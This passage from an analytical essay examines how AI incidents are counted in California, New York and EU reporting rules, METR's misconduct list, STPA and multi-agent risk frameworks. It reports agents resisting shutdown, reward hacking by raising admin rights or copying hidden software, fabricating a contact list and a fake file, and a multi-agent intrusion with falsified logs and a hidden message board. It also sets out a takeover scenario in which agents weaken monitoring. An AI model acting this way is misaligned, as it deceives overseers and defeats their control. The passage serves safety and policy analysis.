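Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, supplied 13 cases involving Claude Mythos Preview, seven involving Opus 4.7 and one involving Opus 4.6. Anthropic's large share of the cases doesn't show that its models misbehave more often than others, because companies that publish more detailed accounts of misconduct will have more entries. METR also warns that companies may have missed or not disclosed much more severe incidents.

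The cases from METR's own tests are also a selection. METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and chose the 18 incidents that seemed most interesting in a quick review, so dividing 18 by the number of test runs would not give a rate of cheating. METR left out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, so experiments like Palisade's are not included.

METR uses the agent as its unit. It scores each incident for deception and for overreach, which it defines as how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond its intended scope. Both scores have four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. A grader running on Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier. Seven of the incidents involve the same model, so a grader from another developer would be a useful check on the scores.

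The agent overreached and deceived in 25 incidents, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. In the 44 incidents, no agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. That conclusion may not apply to the July intrusion, where METR's search missed some falsified log entries.

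Because this list only includes cases where an agent acted knowingly, it covers misconduct more than control failures. It would leave out an obedient agent in a faulty scaffold, even if the scaffold restarted the work many times. The inclusion rule in Bouke's audit has a similar effect.

### Cases A, B and C under each definition

The table applies these definitions to the three invented cases: the agent that edits a shutdown script, the recovery program that restarts work after a stop, and the four runs that together send customer records to a stranger. It assumes that the model is large enough for both state laws and has systemic risk under EU law, that the system is high-risk, that the Article 73 duty is in force, and that nobody died or was injured. The table quotes the words that decide each case.

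| Definition | Case A: script edited | Case B: work restarted | Case C: records leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" and no deception | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" and no deception | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" and no deception |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Not reportable: led to none of the listed harms | Not reportable: a "malfunctioning", but none of the listed harms | Unclear: may infringe obligations that protect "fundamental rights" |
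| EU Code of Practice | Not reportable: no "serious harm" | Not reportable: no "serious harm" | Unclear: may be a "serious cybersecurity breach" or infringe "fundamental rights" |
| METR's list | Qualifies, unless the test was "designed to elicit" it | Does not qualify: no agent "knowingly" overreached | Does not qualify: no agent "knowingly" overreached |

Cases A and B fall below the harm thresholds in all the official rules, so choosing another unit would not make them reportable. The same is true of case C in California and New York, unless the leak did more than $1 billion in damage and the other conditions for a catastrophic risk applied. A regulator that relied on these reports would receive no warning about agents that repeatedly resisted shutdown without hurting anyone. The European code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.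 A provider must include patterns of near misses in a report if they are probably connected with a serious incident, but near misses alone don't trigger a report.

Case C is unclear in Europe because the protection of personal data is a fundamental right there. It is also unclear whether "an AI system" malfunctioned under Article 73. If one company sold the agents and the shared folder as a single product, all four runs could belong to one system, and their combined effect could be its malfunction. If the customer had assembled four separate products, the system that failed would be harder to identify. The European code would cover four runs of one model more easily, because it requires only that the "involvement" of a provider's model led to the harm, directly or indirectly.

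The choice of noun matters more when someone is hurt. Suppose the agent in case B manages drug doses at a hospital, and the restarted run gives a patient a harmful dose after a doctor has ordered the agent to stop. Article 73 would quite clearly cover this, because a system malfunctioned and seriously harmed someone's health. In California, coverage would depend on what "loss of control of a frontier model" means. The hospital could not stop the model from running, so in one sense it had lost control of the model. But the model stopped the only time it received an order to, so a developer could argue that the hospital had instead lost control of the recovery program.

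Suppose the leaked records in case C include the address of someone in hiding, and an attacker uses it to find and injure that person. Under the European definition, the leak may have "indirectly" led to serious harm to health. In California, the developer could argue that nobody lost control of a model, because each run did what its user wanted. California's definition could therefore exclude a failure of the group even though the injury requirement was met. In case A, the model itself defeated the stop, so an injury that followed would probably count under any of the official definitions.

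### What the reports contain

California's reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same four items. A developer could complete either form without stating how many runs took part, what scaffold they used or whether any run tried to stop.

The European code requires more. A full report must identify the model and describe the chain of events, the inputs and outputs that contributed, and any safeguards that failed. Because such information may, in the code's words, be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident, companies must keep track of it beforehand. These records could help an investigator distinguish a model's conduct from a fault in the scaffold, though the list does not specifically mention retries, stop orders or messages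 between agents.

The public will see little of the incident reports submitted to California and New York, because both states exempt them from their public records laws. Each state must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, anonymised and aggregated, from 1 January 2027 in California and 1 January 2028 in New York. Neither law specifies whether the summaries should count reports, events or models.

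## Does one unit have to be chosen?

The officials who write California's first annual summary will have to decide what to count. They could use one unit for every incident. Researchers have argued for using the whole system and for using the group, and AI companies sometimes act as if the model were the main unit. The officials could also choose the unit based on the claim they want to make.

### The model, because it travels

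The argument for choosing the model as the unit is that its weights can outlast any scaffold or environment it runs in. A company can delete a scaffold and close a test environment, then load the same weights into a new product, which will have whatever tendencies the model learned in training. Models that the company later develops from those weights may also have these tendencies.

OpenAI seems to have acted on this reasoning after the July intrusion into Hugging Face. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped training and running the model and any others derived from it, and on 29 July it shut down a checkpoint it had overlooked. These steps would achieve little if the only fault was in the software store, though a company might take them before it knew the cause. Anthropic relies on a similar idea when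 it asks Claude to behave well even if other safeguards fail.

The weakness of this position is that a tendency appears only in some surroundings. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper introducing a safety benchmark for agents, therefore distinguishes model safety, which concerns a model's responses, from agent safety, which is a property of a model combined with a particular harness and environment.

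### The system, because safety depends on control

Safety engineers reached a similar view long before AI agents existed. In Nancy Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a system is safe while it stays within set limits, called safety constraints. A controller (a person, an organisation or a program) keeps it within those limits by giving orders and receiving feedback. An accident means that this control was inadequate, even if every component worked as designed.

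Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the theory to AI. They use its method of analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Map the control structure, including who gives orders to what and what feedback comes back.
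3. Look for unsafe control actions, where an order is missing, unnecessary, badly timed or in force for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out why each of these might happen, and why a good order might not take effect.

Two of OpenAI's decisions before the intrusion would count as unsafe control actions. On 27 June, staff let a test continue after a security alert, so they did not give a necessary order. The pause in cyber tests that followed the software store's shutdown also ended too soon, on 7 July, a day before agents set up a new message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that the agents' messages were significant. In STAMP's terms, they had a flawed process model, a mistaken picture of what they were controlling.

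Classifying decisions this way is easy once the outcome is known. Still, the analysis includes people, and an investigator choosing between the model, the scaffold and the group could leave them out.

### An order that made things worse

Barrett and colleagues demonstrate the method on an imaginary intelligence agency. An AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags any bomb plot to a human officer. The loss to prevent is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a plot that nobody identifies. The human supervisors who control the system check samples of flagged and unflagged messages, compare the flags with other intelligence, and can retrain the agent or change its instructions.

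In one scenario, the supervisors order the agent to always flag a certain term. The agent learns that this will produce more false alarms than the officers can screen, so it leaves the term unflagged. The supervisors may then enforce the order, which increases the danger because the officers could miss a real plot among the false alarms.

An investigator who used the model as the unit would correctly record disobedience, but in this case obeying was more dangerous. Barrett and colleagues trace the problem partly to the supervisors, who did not understand what their order would do. Retraining the agent to obey would not correct that misunderstanding. Giving the agent a way to report the problem before departing from its orders would address both the disobedience and the misunderstanding.

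The same readiness to override an order would be alarming in an agent with worse judgement. An analyst using STPA can list such a tendency as a cause, but Barrett and colleagues do not try to work out how to give an agent the right goals. They also leave out interactions between several agents, so their version would need extending to explain the July message board. They tested it only on this invented case and did not compare it with other methods.

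### The group, because safe agents can be unsafe together

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for choosing the group as the unit of analysis. A property is compositional if a system of agents has it whenever each agent has it alone. The paper shows that safety is not compositional by giving pairs of agents that are safe on every input separately but unsafe together. This proves that such pairs exist, but not that they are common. The paper also points out that a system of agents is itself a bigger agent, so someone who prefers the system view can accept the proof and treat the whole group as one agent.

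*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises testing how agents behave together even if each has passed its own safety tests. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) goes further and argues that safety is a property of how models interact, not of isolated models.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, provides some experimental support. With a small model, Llama 3B, changing only the order of the agents shifted the system's approval rate by up to 59 percentage points. The weights alone cannot explain that difference. But the order of agents is usually part of the software that runs them, so one could equally call this an effect of the scaffold.

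The Gradient Institute argues for the group as the unit of analysis in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which it wrote for the Australian government. It says multi-agent failures "do not decompose across individual agents", so organisations have to govern the system of interacting agents. It explains these failures with three terms. A risk factor is a condition that makes failure more likely, a mechanism is the process by which that condition leads to failure, and a failure mode is the specific way the system fails.

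One of its examples comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

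Nothing checked the agents' shared beliefs against the facts (the risk factor), and the agents treated one another's files as evidence (the mechanism). The failure mode was what the institute calls "shared-understanding drift". One model made up the false claim, but it persisted because of the group. The organisers banned o3 after it had spread false information for months, a remedy that targeted the model rather than the group.

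STPA starts with a loss and works back to the orders and feedback that could allow it, while the institute's vocabulary starts with the conditions of a deployment and works forward to what might go wrong. In STPA, a hazard will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough, but a deployment can have a risk factor and still succeed. Neither method gives a way to count incidents by cause, since one risk factor can contribute to several failure modes and one failure mode can have several risk factors.

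The institute also uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. The term fits case C, in which four harmless steps together leaked customer records. The institute thinks such a failure can be attributed only to the participating agents together.

### The unit that fits the claim

*Boiling the Frog* comes close to a fourth position when it distinguishes model safety from agent safety by what researchers evaluate. If we extend that distinction to incidents, the unit should depend on the claim being made. "Mythos 5 is reckless in security work" is a claim about a model, "this coding tool stops when its user tells it to" is about a model and scaffold together, and "the agents' messages made the attack larger" is about a group.

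On this view, the first three positions conflict only if someone insists on using one unit for everything. However, two reports of the same event may be hard to compare unless each specifies its claim. A flexible rule also gives the reporter more room to choose a convenient claim.

### Disposition or misconfiguration?

A developer has an interest in blaming the test environment for a failure, because a network fault sounds temporary and easy to repair, while a reckless model casts doubt on the product. Anthropic blamed its own incidents mainly on operational faults until further tests suggested that the models were also at fault.

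OpenAI describes the July intrusion as "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", which refers to both the models and their circumstances. But OpenAI also reports similar conduct in training, without the rare combination of tasks, persistence and messages that it blames for the July intrusion. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time. In another, an agent had to recreate software that it could not see. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward.

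Neither exercise was part of ExploitGym, and OpenAI mentions no message board in either. They make the July behaviour look less like an exception, though they do not show that the model would attack an outside company in ordinary use. Attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure dropped greatly under production software and prompts, but a tendency that a prompt suppresses may return when researchers run the same weights without that prompt, as they did in July.

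One reply to the relabelling objection is that a claim of "misconfiguration" needs its own test. If a faulty environment is enough to explain a failure, other models should fail at similar rates in it, and the original model should behave well elsewhere. A developer who offers this explanation without either comparison has described a cause without showing that the model was not at fault. The same tests would expose the opposite mistake, in which a contractor blames the model's recklessness for a failure caused by the contractor's badly built network.

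Sometimes the label is simply right. Calling the lost stop order in case B a software fault hides no disposition.

### When every fault becomes loss of control

The system view can be criticized for the opposite reason, that it counts too many failures as loss of control. Under STAMP, control is lost whenever a system with such controls violates its safety constraints. In another of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, the intelligence agency decides to update its monitoring but takes too long to do so, and a plot goes unnoticed in the meantime. The agent has done nothing it was told not to do, but the delay would still count as a loss of control, as would an agent hiding plots on purpose.

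The *International AI Safety Report*, whose definition Barrett and colleagues quote, reserves the term "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If a register also counted ordinary faults as loss of control, they would make up most of its total, and the large number would alarm readers.

STPA's categories offer a partial filter because they separate cases in which the controller gives a wrong order, or none, from cases in which an order fails to take effect. Counting only failed orders would exclude OpenAI's decision of 27 June but still include the agency's slow update and case B. A register also needs to record whether an agent exceeded its limits or kept working after it should have stopped. Investigators can then use the broad analysis to find causes without calling every cause an AI out of control.

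### One model behind many agents

The description "a group of 700 agents attacked Hugging Face" omits that about 95% of the agents ran on one research model. A reader might conclude that any large group of agents would do the same, when the cause could be that this model had learned to collaborate without permission.

The group view can include this information. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists as a risk factor "model monoculture", in which agents share a base model or training and therefore the same blind spots. But agents on different models can be less independent than they seem. The institute cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In AI Village, the belief in the contact list spread even though the agents ran on a mixture of models from different companies.

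Listing monoculture as a background condition may still understate its role. If a group of other models would not have attacked Hugging Face, the research model was a necessary cause of the attack, and operators should keep it out of groups. Anyone making a claim about a group should therefore report the share of agents running on each model and, where possible, the result of rerunning the group with other models. Without the rerun, the July attack can be attributed equally well to the group or to how this model behaves in groups.

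### Choosing the unit after the event

A reporter who can choose the unit after seeing the results can often choose the conclusion too. In UK AISI's tests, a critic could cite 19 unsanctioned actions while a defender cited one campaign. Allowing the unit to depend on the claim makes this easier, because the reporter then has a plausible justification for either choice.

The remedy is to choose some units in advance. The Gradient Institute recommends assigning responsibility to particular roles or system owners before a failure, so that accountability does not depend on finding a decisive step afterwards. OpenAI plans to list triggers for escalating an incident, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs. The first trigger would cover blocked attempts, and the second could cover a group before any of its members had caused harm.

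A list written in advance will miss failures that nobody has thought of. OpenAI acknowledges that agents can behave in new ways that don't fit its existing categories, and before 2026 few companies would have listed a message board hidden in a software store. Investigators should therefore be free to add a unit after an event, as long as they still report the result under the original one. A developer could then add that a faulty network caused a breach, but the breach would stay on its model's record.

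### What OpenAI repaired

OpenAI did not choose one unit when it responded to the intrusion. It acted at every level within days, then announced longer-term changes.

| Level | OpenAI's remedies |
|---|---|
| Model | Locked away the weights and expanded training against unauthorised actions |
| Monitoring around the model | Extended automated review of agents' reasoning, with a goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes |
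| Group | Disabled 311 repositories used for the message board and planned training on messages from unverified channels |
| Environment | Removed the software store from the agents' research environment and restricted network access |

This is informal evidence that OpenAI did not trust a repair at any single level to be enough. It is weak evidence about causes, because a company in an emergency has good reason to close every route it can find before it knows which one mattered.

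If no similar attack follows, it will still be unclear which repair prevented one. Each of the four levels can be either repaired or unrepaired, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The July incident happened with none of the repairs in place, and OpenAI's later experience will show what happens with all of them, but the other 14 combinations remain untested. Locking away the weights may have been enough, or the network restrictions might have been enough with the same model still running.

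The order of the repairs doesn't help much. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, before it locked away the weights, so the tests that had provoked the attack were no longer running when most of the other changes took effect.

Nobody should try the missing combinations on a live network, but researchers could try some in simulation. OpenAI put the research model's checkpoints in restricted storage, so someone could still test the same weights if OpenAI gave them access.

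OpenAI says that one repair, its present system for monitoring agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That alert would have prevented the attack only if the team had acted on it, and the team did not act on an alert in June.

### Ajeya Cotra's reading

Ajeya Cotra was one of the three outside investigators who examined the July agents' behaviour. In a personal assessment, not made on behalf of her employer or colleagues, she compared the intrusion with typical publicly known cases of cheating from six months earlier. Those cases involved single agents that edited tests or opened answer files. In July, over a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted individual runs. She wrote that, compared with the earlier cases, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

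The takeover she has in mind would begin inside an AI company. If agents became more cooperative, ambitious and deceptive by the same amount again, they might try to keep a hidden group of themselves running on the company's systems. She thinks frontier agents will probably be capable of this within six months. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, and might gradually gain control of its AI development.

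Cotra and OpenAI largely agree on what happened in July. OpenAI compares it with the normal operation of its products, where it looks like an outlier, while Cotra compares it with earlier misconduct by agents, where it looks like the latest point on a steep curve. Cotra's unit of analysis is a population of agents that can continue as individual runs end and new models replace old ones. If that is the right unit, locking away one model's weights removes only part of that population.

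Her 50% is an impression with no defined scale. Part of the jump may also reflect greater opportunity, since the earlier agents she describes acted alone and may have had no shared place to write. A fair comparison would give older models the same software store and impossible tasks. If they also formed a board and attacked, the change would lie more in the environment than in the agents. If they did not, her case for a rapid change in the agents would be stronger.
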